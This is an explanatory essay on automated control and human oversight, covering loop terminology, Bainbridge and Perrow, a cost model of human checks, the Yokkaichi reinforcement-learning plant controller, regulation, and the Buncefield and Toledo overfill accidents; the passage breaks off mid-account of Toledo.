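# Automated control in industry and the military, and the risks of relying on narrow AI

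## How decisions pass from people to machines

Automated control means running a process with devices that do the watching, deciding and adjusting a person would otherwise do. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, a study by Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) for the US Army Research Laboratory, uses a similar definition from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, in which automation consists of devices that "take the place of human organs of observation, decision, or effort". Refineries, power grids, warehouses and airliners depend on automated control. Armed forces have relied on it since at least the Second World War, when American bombardiers used a mechanical sight to calculate when to release their bombs. The usual reasons for automating are speed and cost. A computer can hold hundreds of valves at their settings all night without tiring, and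 an air defence crew may have only seconds to deal with an incoming missile.

Narrow AI is software that does one bounded job, such as classifying radar tracks or setting valves, whether it follows fixed rules or has learned from data. A general-purpose language model can also do one bounded job, but it is a different kind of program and should be identified as such. A household thermostat, which compares one temperature with one number and switches a boiler, is slightly too simple to count as narrow AI. A radar classifier compares an object's speed, height and heading with stored profiles and returns a label. Training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples, and the network may then return a label or a valve setting that nobody can trace to a written rule.

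Engineers build and inspect these three in very different ways, but they belong in one discussion because each turns measurements into an output that replaces a person's judgement. None of them can account for what its inputs leave out. A thermostat beside an open window, for example, will keep the heating on because it doesn't detect that the window is open. Giving a machine all or part of a decision that a person used to make is delegation, and in all three cases the practical worry is whether anyone will notice a wrong output in time.

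### Four stages and a fuel tank

People usually delegate only part of a task to a machine. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage separately and to a different degree.

When a fuel depot fills a tank from a pipeline without automation, a worker climbs to the roof and lowers a tape to measure the level. The worker then calculates how long the tank will take to fill, decides when to send the flow to another tank, and turns the valve by hand. A gauge that transmits the level to a control room takes over gathering the information. Software that calculates the time remaining and sounds an alarm at a set height takes over the analysis. Software can also take over the choice by selecting the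 next tank, and a motor can turn the valve.

A depot might automate the first two stages and leave the rest to an operator. It might also add a separate switch near the rim of the tank that cuts the flow automatically if fuel reaches it. This crude device performs all four stages. Engineers call it a protection layer, a separate device or procedure meant to stop an accident when ordinary control has failed.

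The split into stages also shows how an operator can formally keep a decision but lose control of it in practice. If the gauge sticks at two-thirds full, the operator still chooses when to close the valve, but both that choice and the software's calculations from the gauge now rest on a false level. Software that only gathers data and recommends actions is called a decision-support system. The name is accurate in that a person formally makes the decision, but that person may have little left to decide.

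The four stages are more useful for describing a design than for predicting what people will do with it. In an exchange with another human-factors researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often do not match what observers see in real ones. Parasuraman and his co-authors had themselves warned that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it.

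### In, on and out of the loop

Under supervisory control, a machine runs the process while a person watches and can intervene. The operator gives instructions to a computer and reads its output instead of handling the process directly.

Military writers classify these arrangements by the person's place in "the loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on autonomous weapons explains the American terms. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop, who must approve each action. When a human is on the loop, the weapon acts by itself, but an operator can monitor it and halt an attack. When the human is out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

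The valve on a fuel tank can work in all three ways. It may wait for an operator to press a button (in the loop), it may close after sixty seconds unless the operator cancels (on the loop), or the switch at the rim may cut the flow at once (out of the loop). The second differs from the third only if the operator has time to cancel. An operator who needs ten seconds to make sense of the screen but has only four is not on the loop, even with a cancel button. It is therefore safer to count people as out of the loop whenever they cannot affect the action in time, whatever the manual calls the arrangement.

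A later version of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that states have not agreed on a definition of these weapons, and that the US categories depend mainly on the operator's role rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. So a device as simple as a float switch can leave the human out of the loop, while an elaborate neural network does not if it only makes suggestions.

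Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article for War on the Rocks, pointed out that the Pentagon's directive does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often assume that US policy does. He also suggested dropping the loop wording because it falsely implies that a person is overseeing the weapon continuously. That criticism is fair, but the terms are still useful if one asks, for each stage, what a person could change and how quickly.

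The terms used for human oversight also carry political weight. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in June 2026, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised that April. The doctrine treats "human in the loop" as current practice and foresees a move to "human on the loop", in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

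More human control is not always safer. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle. The US Navy instructs pilots to keep their hands off the stick, because correcting by hand makes a crash more likely. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) quotes the flight manual's instruction to "remain out of the loop" while monitoring the launch closely. The pilot stays responsible for the aircraft without controlling it. Kahn argues that requiring a human in front of every machine gives a false sense of security, since the person there may not be able to add anything.

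### What automation leaves for the operator

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) studied plants in which computers ran normal operation and people took over when something went wrong. She wrote that a designer who regards operators as unreliable tries to remove them, but can only remove them from the tasks that a machine can do. The operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, they watch the machine and take over from it when necessary.

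Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After years of watching a screen, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner again. The process is also likely to be behaving abnormally when the operator has to take over, so the job requires more skill than usual. Knowledge of the plant fades too, since people retrieve best what they use often, and classroom teaching without practice does little to replace it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

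Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who controlled a process by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who must step in suddenly has had no such preparation, and must either act on very little information or lose time gathering more.

Monitoring an automatic system is also hard. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank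 leaks slowly, a controller that holds the level will open the inlet a little further each hour, and the operator will see a steady level until the valve can open no more. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

Bainbridge's harshest criticism is that an operator who must check the computer's decisions has "an impossible task". The owner installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so no person can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and has no sound basis even for that if the owner brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task.

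She offered remedies, including a short period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and displays that show target values beside actual ones. Each has limits; for example, no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She saw no role for the operator in failures that unfold within a few seconds. The response to these has to be automatic and reliable, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest spending on operator training.

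Bainbridge's short paper draws on small studies of process operators and on experience, and it contains no estimate of how often human monitors fail. But Hawley and colleagues described the same trap well outside the chemical industry, among missile crews whose task was to overrule a machine that the army had bought because it was thought to outperform them. They called it a Catch-22 and concluded that better design and training could reduce the risk but never remove it. They also asked for oversight that is "actual and not theoretical", in which crews decide to fire through conscious thought rather than by going along with the screen.

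### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, from errors of commission, where a person follows its incorrect guidance.

Driver assistance shows how the first kind can take hold. In 2016, weeks before the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the company's president tested the system and admitted in an email to driving past exits while absorbed in messages and calls. In the crash, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel.

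A whole organisation can make an error of commission. At the UK Post Office, a faulty accounting system that used no AI led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. People accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong, and believed that hundreds of shopkeepers had turned to theft. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher on the case who blames management, not the technology.

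The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's output when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. A fighter pilot who grabbed the stick during a catapult launch would be making this mistake. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much it matters to people to know that they can still run the plant, though it might look like algorithm aversion.

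Experimenters have measured how people respond to machine advice, but the definitions are hard to apply because both compare the machine's accuracy with the person's in the case at hand. An investigator can often work that out afterwards, but the operator at the console usually cannot. Advice to trust the machine the right amount is therefore of little use to operators without some sign of when the machine is likely to be wrong.

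### Accidents that nobody could stop

Even a skilled and suitably sceptical operator may act too late, as the sociologist Charles Perrow concluded after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) defined a normal accident as one in which everybody tries hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact in a way no one expected and the result cascades through the system.

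Interactive complexity and tight coupling make this possible. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see or understand. Tight coupling means that parts are linked so directly that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. A depot with one tank, one pipe and a valve has little of either, while a depot with thirty tanks on a shared pipeline, software switching the flow among them, and no spare capacity has much more of both.

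Engineers usually respond by adding warnings and backups. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argued that these make a system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow preferred to divide systems into modules, so that a failure in one would not spread to the next. Where this was impossible and a failure could be catastrophic, as with existing nuclear plants, he thought society should give up the technology.

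Other researchers looked for organisations that should fail by this account but did not. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) draws on observations aboard US aircraft carriers, where young and largely inexperienced crews launch and land jets under severe time pressure. Almost the whole crew changes about every forty months. The researchers credited the ships' record to constant retraining and to the way authority worked on deck. Even the lowest-ranking sailor there could suspend flight operations without asking a superior, was obliged to do so when circumstances required it, and was not punished for being wrong. The crews were also slow to give up methods that worked. Operators logged data from sophisticated radars in grease pencil, and sailors set and checked the arresting cables' indicators by hand. When the Navy cut one ship's training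 period by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw the risks rise.

This is good evidence that organisation matters, but it is weaker as a refutation of Perrow, for reasons given in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011). The researchers were aboard in peacetime, when a carrier can delay or divert its aircraft. Air traffic control, another favourite example, is safe because its designers split the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft well apart, which gives a controller time to correct a mistake. Both are loosely coupled systems, which Perrow's theory predicts will do well. Carrier landings also have a higher accident rate than many other risky activities.

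Dulac and colleagues were just as critical of Perrow's pessimism. They argued that he treated backups as the only way to make a system safer, when engineers can also replace a dangerous material, simplify a design or loosen the connections between its parts. Engineers also don't need to foresee every cause of an accident to protect people from it, since a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone listing all the ways it might sink.

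Perrow's claim is also hard to test. In the 2012 essay he said that Chernobyl, Bhopal and Fukushima were not normal accidents, because managers had failed to play it safe. Investigators can find a management failure behind most disasters, so by that standard few would count as normal accidents. These objections weaken his claim that accidents are inevitable more than they weaken his idea of coupling. Tighter coupling is a specific thing to look for when a machine takes over a decision, because the person it replaces often provided a pause between one step and the next.

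### The price of a human check

Is the pause worth having? A simple model helps, as an illustration only; it measures no real system. A machine watches a stream of cases and raises an alarm when it detects a threat or a fault. Its owner can let it act on every alarm at once, or have a person check each alarm first. Let

- p be the base rate, the share of all cases that are real threats;
- a be the false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that the machine wrongly marks as threats;
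- q be the share of false alarms that the human check fails to catch;
- d be the share of real threats lost to the delay of checking;
- F be the cost of acting on a false alarm;
- M be the cost of a missed threat.

Without a check, false alarms cost (1−p)·a·F per case on average. With a check, only the share q of them gets through, but the delay adds a loss of its own, so the cost is (1−p)·a·q·F + p·d·M. Threats that the machine never flags cost the same either way and drop out. Acting without a check is therefore cheaper when

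p·d·M > (1−p)·a·(1−q)·F.

The left side is the loss from the delay, and the right side is the loss that the check prevents. The model leaves out the checker's wages and assumes that the checker never dismisses a real threat. If that happens, the resulting losses should be counted in d.

In a hypothetical example, a depot fills its tanks 10,000 times, and the fuel is about to overflow in 10 of those fills (p = 0.001). The alarm also sounds in 2 per cent of harmless fills (a = 0.02), which makes about 200 false alarms. An overflow costs $2 million. If an operator has to confirm each alarm before the valve closes, 2 of the 10 overflows happen while the operator is still checking (d = 0.2), at a cost of $4 million. Whether the check is worth $4 million depends on the cost of a needless shutdown and on how accurate the check is.

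| Cost of a needless shutdown (F) | False alarms the check misses (q) | Saved by checking | Lost to delay | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 10% | $0.9 million | $4 million | Act at once |
| $50,000 | 10% | $9 million | $4 million | Check first |
| $50,000 | 70% | $3 million | $4 million | Act at once |
| $50,000 | 100% | nothing | $4 million | Act at once |

The valve should close by itself if a shutdown is cheap, but if a shutdown is expensive, a careful operator who checks first saves twice what the delay costs. With a weapon, firing by mistake may kill a friendly aircrew or a planeload of passengers, so the case for checking is very strong, provided that the check works.

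The third row shows how easily that proviso fails. The same operator still catches three false alarms in ten, but the check already costs more than it saves, even though the machine has not changed. Lost practice, a long quiet shift or a habit of agreeing with the screen can be enough to raise q. The opposite habit is also harmful, because with about twenty false alarms for every real one, operators may start to dismiss them all and miss real overflows.

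Designers can also reduce d. An alarm set lower on the tank wall gives the operator more time, and if d falls to zero, the check loses nothing to delay. A faster process raises d. As q approaches 1, though, the right side of the inequality shrinks to zero, and any delay that loses even a few real threats makes the check a net loss. The operator still presses the button, but the check takes time and catches nothing.

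## A chemical plant run by a learning controller

Operators at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every fifteen minutes, day and night. The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, and belongs to ENEOS Materials, which was part of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. In January 2022, a controller that had learned the job on a simulator took over both valves. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, developed the controller's algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The companies describe the controller as the first reinforcement learning system that any plant has formally adopted for direct control.

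A distillation column is a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. The hydrocarbons in this one boil at nearly the same temperature, so the level of liquid inside has to stay steady for the butadiene to come out pure. The column runs on waste heat and steam. Because steam costs money, the operators were trying to use as much waste heat as they could without disturbing the level, and sudden rain or snow could upset the balance.

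### Why people still set the valves

Most automatic valves in industry run under PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative, which Nicolas Minorsky proposed in 1922. The controller calculates the error e, the gap between the target and the measured value, and sets the valve by adding three terms:

valve setting = K₁·e + K₂·(sum of e over time) + K₃·(rate of change of e).

The first term of the PID formula makes a larger correction the further the level is from its target. The second keeps growing while any error remains, so a constant disturbance cannot hold the level permanently low. The third damps the response when the level is already moving quickly. Engineers tune the three constants for each loop. A basic loop connects one measurement to one valve, and the formula does not include the price of steam or what a second valve is doing. According to Yokogawa (2022), PID control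 also performs poorly when several outside disturbances occur at once.

Model predictive control adds a mathematical model of the process. At each step the computer predicts how the column would respond over the next hour or two to various sequences of valve movements. It picks the cheapest sequence that stays within the limits, carries out the first movement, and repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) calls this explicit handling of limits the method's major advantage. Its weaknesses are that it depends on a good model and needs a lot of computing time when the process is strongly nonlinear. The Yokkaichi staff had tried to automate the two valves with both their ordinary control system and "advanced process control", the family that includes model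 predictive control, but had failed. The companies give no details of those attempts, so an outsider can't tell whether a better model would have worked.

### Training by score

Reinforcement learning does most of its calculating before the controller goes to work. Engineers define a state (the column's levels, temperatures and flows at a given moment), a set of actions (movements of the valves) and a reward, which is a score for what happens next. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Training consists of trying actions, recording the scores and adjusting the policy so as to maximise the expected value of

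r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for a little less. Once training is over, the controller only has to look up what its policy prescribes for the current state.

What the controller learns depends heavily on its reward function. Suppose, for illustration, that the hourly reward is −(w·d + s), where d is how far the level is from its target in percentage points, s is the steam used in tonnes, and w is a weight that the engineers choose. Holding the level exactly on target with 10 tonnes of steam scores −10. Letting it drift by 3 points with 6 tonnes scores −12 if w is 2, but −9 if w is 1. With the lower weight, the controller will learn to let the level drift. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute, called the design of the reward function the key to reinforcement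 learning. The companies' announcements give the goals for the Yokkaichi column but not the function, so outsiders cannot check how it weighs steam use against stability.

Yokogawa and the Nara group introduced the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018 using a model of a vinyl acetate plant. Dynamic policy programming penalises large changes from one version of the policy to the next, which keeps learning stable when there are few trials to learn from. The kernel part estimates the value of an action from similar situations the controller has already encountered. The factorial part splits the choice of action into smaller choices. If ten valves can each move in ten ways, there are ten billion combinations, but a controller that scores each valve separately considers only a hundred options.

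*Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) presents a related algorithm with a faster kernel calculation, for plants with many sensors. In a commercial plant simulator, it learned a stable policy without access to the underlying model. Yokogawa had tried FKDPP on physical equipment in 2019, using a training rig of three water tanks with random disturbances to the flow. FKDPP can build a control model in thirty learning trials, according to Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*. Thirty is very few for reinforcement learning, but still far too many to run by trial and error on a working column.

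### From the simulator to routine use

The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Yokogawa's Keiichiro Kobuchi proposed it to Masataka Masutani, who ran production engineering at the plant's owner. The two had served together on a committee that wrote guidelines for the ministry on judging how reliable AI is in plant safety. A second edition, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), came out while the project was under way.

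Engineers first built a dynamic model of the column in a Yokogawa simulator and trained the controller there. They then checked its instructions against live readings and past operating records, including those from periods when something had gone wrong, and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with what it proposed. When the engineers could not easily explain the controller's behaviour, or its energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training. This account comes from a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, reported in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored.

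For six months after that, the controller only gave advice. Operators reviewed each recommendation and, if they accepted it, typed the setting into the plant's control system themselves. This left each decision to them while they saw how the controller behaved on the real column.

The engineers connected the controller to the valves, and it ran the column continuously for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura said that nobody had to take over and that no product fell outside its specification. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators were able to stop the controller themselves, but some evidently felt they needed permission, unlike the carrier crews that Rochlin and colleagues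 studied.

After a maintenance shutdown, the controller resumed work and ran for about a year while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. A Yokogawa consultant told Chemical Processing in December 2025 that it was still running, and Sakura said in 2026 that it had operated for more than four years without problems caused by the model. Its tolerance is plus or minus 5 per cent around the target level, which the staff want to narrow to about 2 per cent. The plant is not typical. Sundeep Ravande, who sells software to the industry, told Chemical Processing that many of his customers still rely on paper, binders and walkie-talkies.

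### Forty per cent less steam

The best-known result, reported by the vendor and the customer, is a 40 per cent cut in steam use and the associated carbon dioxide emissions. Yokogawa (2023) gives the baseline in a footnote as the steam the plant used to maintain the liquid level when people set the valves. The saving therefore applies to one use of steam on one column, and is measured against human operators rather than a well-built predictive controller. The companies have not given the tonnage in their announcements, or explained how they allowed for changes in weather, feed and output between the two periods.

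A large saving is still believable. A person adjusting two valves every fifteen minutes would sensibly keep some steam in reserve, while a controller that adjusts both together and does not tire can run closer to the limit. One of the plant's staff said that a human cannot operate the two valves at the same time. The owner benefited more from the controller's constant monitoring than from its speed, and the operators no longer had to do a tedious chore.

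The evidence that the controller is robust is weaker. In 2023 Yokogawa listed as a benefit that the same control model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. Yokogawa later reported that a new version of the model, with changes based on data from the first run, started work in April 2022, after the shutdown. Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* also describes engineers refining the model during the shutdown. Yokogawa's two accounts might both be true if the revisions were small or unrelated to the plant modifications. But because engineers retuned the model when the plant changed, its continued use is weak evidence that a control policy works on a changed plant without retuning.

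### What stayed with people

ENEOS Materials let the controller choose and change two valve settings. People still decide what the column should produce, what level it should hold, what the reward should favour and when to replace the model. The controller works within fixed rule-based limits, and operators watch it and can switch it off. Sakura's rule was that the AI was "never the only safety barrier", and the plant kept its existing alarms, its interlocks (devices that block an action unless certain conditions hold) and its emergency shutdown and fire protection systems. These are separate protection layers that don't rely on the learned policy to recognise danger.

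The operators are therefore on the loop, and they can probably intervene in time. A process that people once managed with an adjustment every fifteen minutes usually gives them minutes to react. If something in the column happens faster than that, the shutdown devices activate automatically.

A slow fault that the simulator never contained, such as a valve that gradually clogs, is harder to handle. Bloor and colleagues distinguish uncertainty within a known model, such as a varying feed, from doubt about whether the model describes the plant at all. Training on many simulated variations helps mainly with the first. A kernel method judges a new situation by its similarity to earlier ones, so it has the least relevant data when the plant differs most from the simulator. Yokogawa defines autonomous control AI as able to handle unfamiliar situations only "to a certain extent". The engineers looked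 at how the controller would have responded to past problems, but the companies haven't published the results. They also don't describe any case where a sensor failed or a valve stuck while the controller was running.

An operator might not recognise such a fault in time, either. The staff say that the controller sometimes makes moves that humans would never think of, and that they learn from watching it. But a strange move can also be the first sign that a sensor is wrong, and people who have seen many strange moves turn out well will be slow to question the next one. The staff's confidence has risen steeply since the nervous phone calls of 2022, and one of them has put the controller's reliability at 100 per cent.

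Their fallback deserves more attention than the companies give it. The staff say that if things go wrong, they can stop the AI and return to normal operation of the control system. For these two valves, though, normal operation meant setting them by hand, because conventional automation had failed. Adjusting the valves every fifteen minutes would mean about 35,000 adjustments in a year of continuous running. The controller now makes those adjustments, so operators could lose their skill in the way Bainbridge described. Masutani said the retirement of experienced staff was one of the pressures behind the project, and their successors may never have run the column manually for a whole winter. The companies don't mention regular manual shifts or simulator drills. The plant already has a simulator good enough to train the controller, and could presumably use it to train people too.

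### What researchers have not solved

Safety limits are the main technical obstacle to using such controllers more widely. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) calls hard constraints "a major challenge" in process control. The process must satisfy a hard constraint, such as a maximum temperature, at every moment. The standard framework for reinforcement learning with constraints limits only the expected total of violations. Suppose a reactor may spend an average of at most one minute a day above its temperature limit. A policy would satisfy this rule even if it kept the reactor within the limit for 99 days and then overheated it for 100 minutes on the hundredth.

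Bloor and colleagues point out that chemical plants typically need hard safety guarantees both during and after the controller's training, whereas most methods offer only safety on average after training. Adding a penalty to the reward for each violation does not guarantee safety, and the right size of penalty is hard to find. Researchers are working on controllers that predict violations, keep a margin from the limit, or solve a small optimisation problem before each action to rule out forbidden ones. Standard reinforcement learning also lacks the proofs of stability that control engineers expect. The engineers at Yokkaichi dealt with this by putting fixed limits around the policy, which is simpler than making the policy itself provably safe.

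Testing a policy before using it is also difficult. Plants have years of records, but only of what happened under the old controller. One statistical method reweights each past run by how likely the new policy would have been to make the same moves. If the old controller always set a valve to 40 per cent and the new one would choose 42, the run gets a weight of zero. Most industrial controllers are deterministic in this way. The records can also mislead if equipment has aged since. These problems are a good reason to value the six months of operator review at Yokkaichi above the checks on past data, because only the review showed how the real column responded to the controller's choices.

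Bloor and colleagues found a persistent gap between reinforcement learning's success in simulation and its use in industry, although they describe some work on real equipment, including acidity control in open photobioreactors. They expect reinforcement learning to work best as an addition to classical control. For processes that engineers understand well, they favor letting it choose targets while proven controllers operate the valves. ENEOS Materials let reinforcement learning set the valves directly, but only where the proven controllers had already failed.

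### The limits officials have set

Governments have begun to recommend limits on such systems. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight other agencies, from the US, Australia and five allied countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, from dams to chemical plants. The agencies' firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. One reason is that an operator may act on a model's plausible but false answer. Companies typically use language models in their business networks, on data exported from the plant, and predictive models closer to the machinery.

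Other parts of the guidance apply to controllers like FKDPP, which is not a language model. CISA and its partners advise owners to ask first whether an established technology would do, and to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also recommend keeping a way to switch back to conventional automation or manual control, and training operators to preserve manual skills, such as checking the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. The Yokkaichi plant meets the first recommendation and has a way to switch back, but it lets the controller act without approval, which goes further than the agencies advise. The guidance is voluntary, and no Japanese agency signed it.

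European law will be binding, though narrower. The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 covers safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". An independent body must assess them, as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains. In a *Joint industry position*, industry groups asked the European Commission to postpone the assessment rules for AI by at least 24 months. In July 2026 the EU amended the regulation through a wider package, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. A UK Government memorandum explains that the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will now apply to machinery through additions the Commission must make to the Machinery Regulation, rather than directly. The Machinery Regulation's general start date is still 20 January 2027, according to a 2026 paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly.

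A copy of the Yokkaichi controller in Europe would probably not need the independent assessment that the regulation requires for safety components that learn, because its designers left the safety functions to conventional devices. A manufacturer would need the assessment if it let a learning system decide when to trigger the emergency shutdown.

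## Buncefield and Toledo: gauges and alarms that failed the operators

The engineers at Yokkaichi relied on ordinary alarms, interlocks and shutdown devices to catch any mistake by the learning controller. These devices follow fixed rules and use simple sensors, but they can fail too. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, the instruments gave the operators no warning that a tank was about to overflow. At a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in 2022, the operators received thousands of alarms in a day and did not act on the most important ones. In both accidents, flammable liquid escaped from an overfilled vessel, formed a vapour cloud and caught fire.

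### The gauge on Tank 912

Buncefield, in Hemel Hempstead, was the fifth largest fuel distribution site in the UK. Part of it belonged to Hertfordshire Oil Storage Limited, a joint venture between Total and Chevron that Total ran day to day. At 6:50 p.m. on Saturday 10 December 2005, unleaded petrol began flowing by pipeline into the company's Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. An automatic gauge measured the fuel level and displayed it in the control room, and the software had three alarms set at different heights. A separate high-level switch above all three was supposed to close the valves and sound a final alarm if the fuel reached it.

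According to *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority (the two agencies that jointly regulate major hazards in England and Wales), the gauge reading stopped rising at 3:05 a.m., although the tank was still filling. All three alarms took their level from the gauge, so none could sound. The supervisors usually relied on the alarms to control filling, and without one they had no reason to think the tank was nearly full.

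Someone could have noticed the frozen reading in the two and a half hours before petrol started spilling from the roof vents at 5:37 a.m. But the supervisors had one screen for the whole gauging system and could fully view only one tank at a time. The window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four others. The supervisors also couldn't see how fast the petrol was arriving, because another site controlled the pipeline. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. In a tank with 900 cubic metres of space left, that change would cut the time to overflow from 98 minutes to 60.

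The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August, or about once a week. Sometimes the supervisors freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and other times they called Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that maintained it. Nobody found out why it kept sticking. Staff did not enter the 14 failures in the electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. Later versions of the gauging software could sound an alarm if a level stayed still while a tank was filling, but the depot had not upgraded.

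The supervisors had lost confidence in the system and brought a small alarm clock into the control room, partly to remind them when tanks were nearly full. They worked twelve-hour shifts and, with overtime, sometimes worked 84 hours in seven days. Management was slow to add another supervisor, and the supervisors resisted the idea because they would have lost overtime pay.

### The missing padlock

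The high-level switch should still have stopped the flow. If the lid floating on the petrol inside the tank rose high enough, it would lift a weight and trigger the shutdown. Technicians could test the circuit by raising a lever on the switch, which simulated a full tank. They then had to return the lever to horizontal and padlock it there.

The padlock mattered because the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had designed the switch to detect low levels as well. Technicians would test a low-level switch by lowering the lever, but lowering it on a switch guarding against overfilling disabled the device. TAV did not explain this to its customers, and Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was there only to prevent tampering. They installed the switch without the padlock in July 2004. After each periodic test, technicians left the lever either in the disabled position or free to fall into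 it, so testing the switch could disable it. After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal.

Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, but neither device did. A stuck gauge shows a steady reading, as a working gauge does when nobody is filling the tank, and a disabled high-level switch is as quiet as a working one until the level gets too high. The control-room screen also displayed a red emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected, and some supervisors did not know this. To stop the pipeline, they would have had to telephone another terminal or use a call point on the neighbouring site.

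The vapour spread in the still air until the cloud was about 360 metres across and extended beyond the depot. Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed it and alerted the staff. At 6:01 a.m. someone pressed the fire alarm button, which started the firefighting water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. By then more than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped.

The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody. The regulators thought the toll might have been worse had it not happened early on a Sunday, when the nearby industrial estate was quiet. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. The British Safety Council's *Buncefield explosion 20 years on* (2025) reports that the incident affected more than 2,000 homes and 600 businesses. Firefighters used 786,000 litres of foam concentrate and 53 million litres of clean water, according to Loss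 Prevention Bulletin's *Buncefield* (2025). Some of the foam and fuel leaked through the walls around the tanks and reached the chalk aquifer below.

Courts convicted five companies, and the Environment Agency's *Buncefield 20 years since the incident that changed how we regulate* (2025) puts the total fines and costs at £9.5 million. Motherwell's fine was £1,000. The judge said the failings had more to do with slackness, inefficiency and complacency than with cost cutting.

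### From a level reading to a fire at Toledo

The Toledo accident also began with a misleading level reading. During maintenance in 2022, BP, which ran the refinery, replaced an instrument on a drum that separated water from naphtha, a flammable liquid. Water would start spilling into the naphtha outlet at a reading of 100 per cent on the old instrument but 69 per cent on the new one, and nobody told the operators. On the evening of 19 September the reading climbed to 69 per cent and stayed there while water spilled over.

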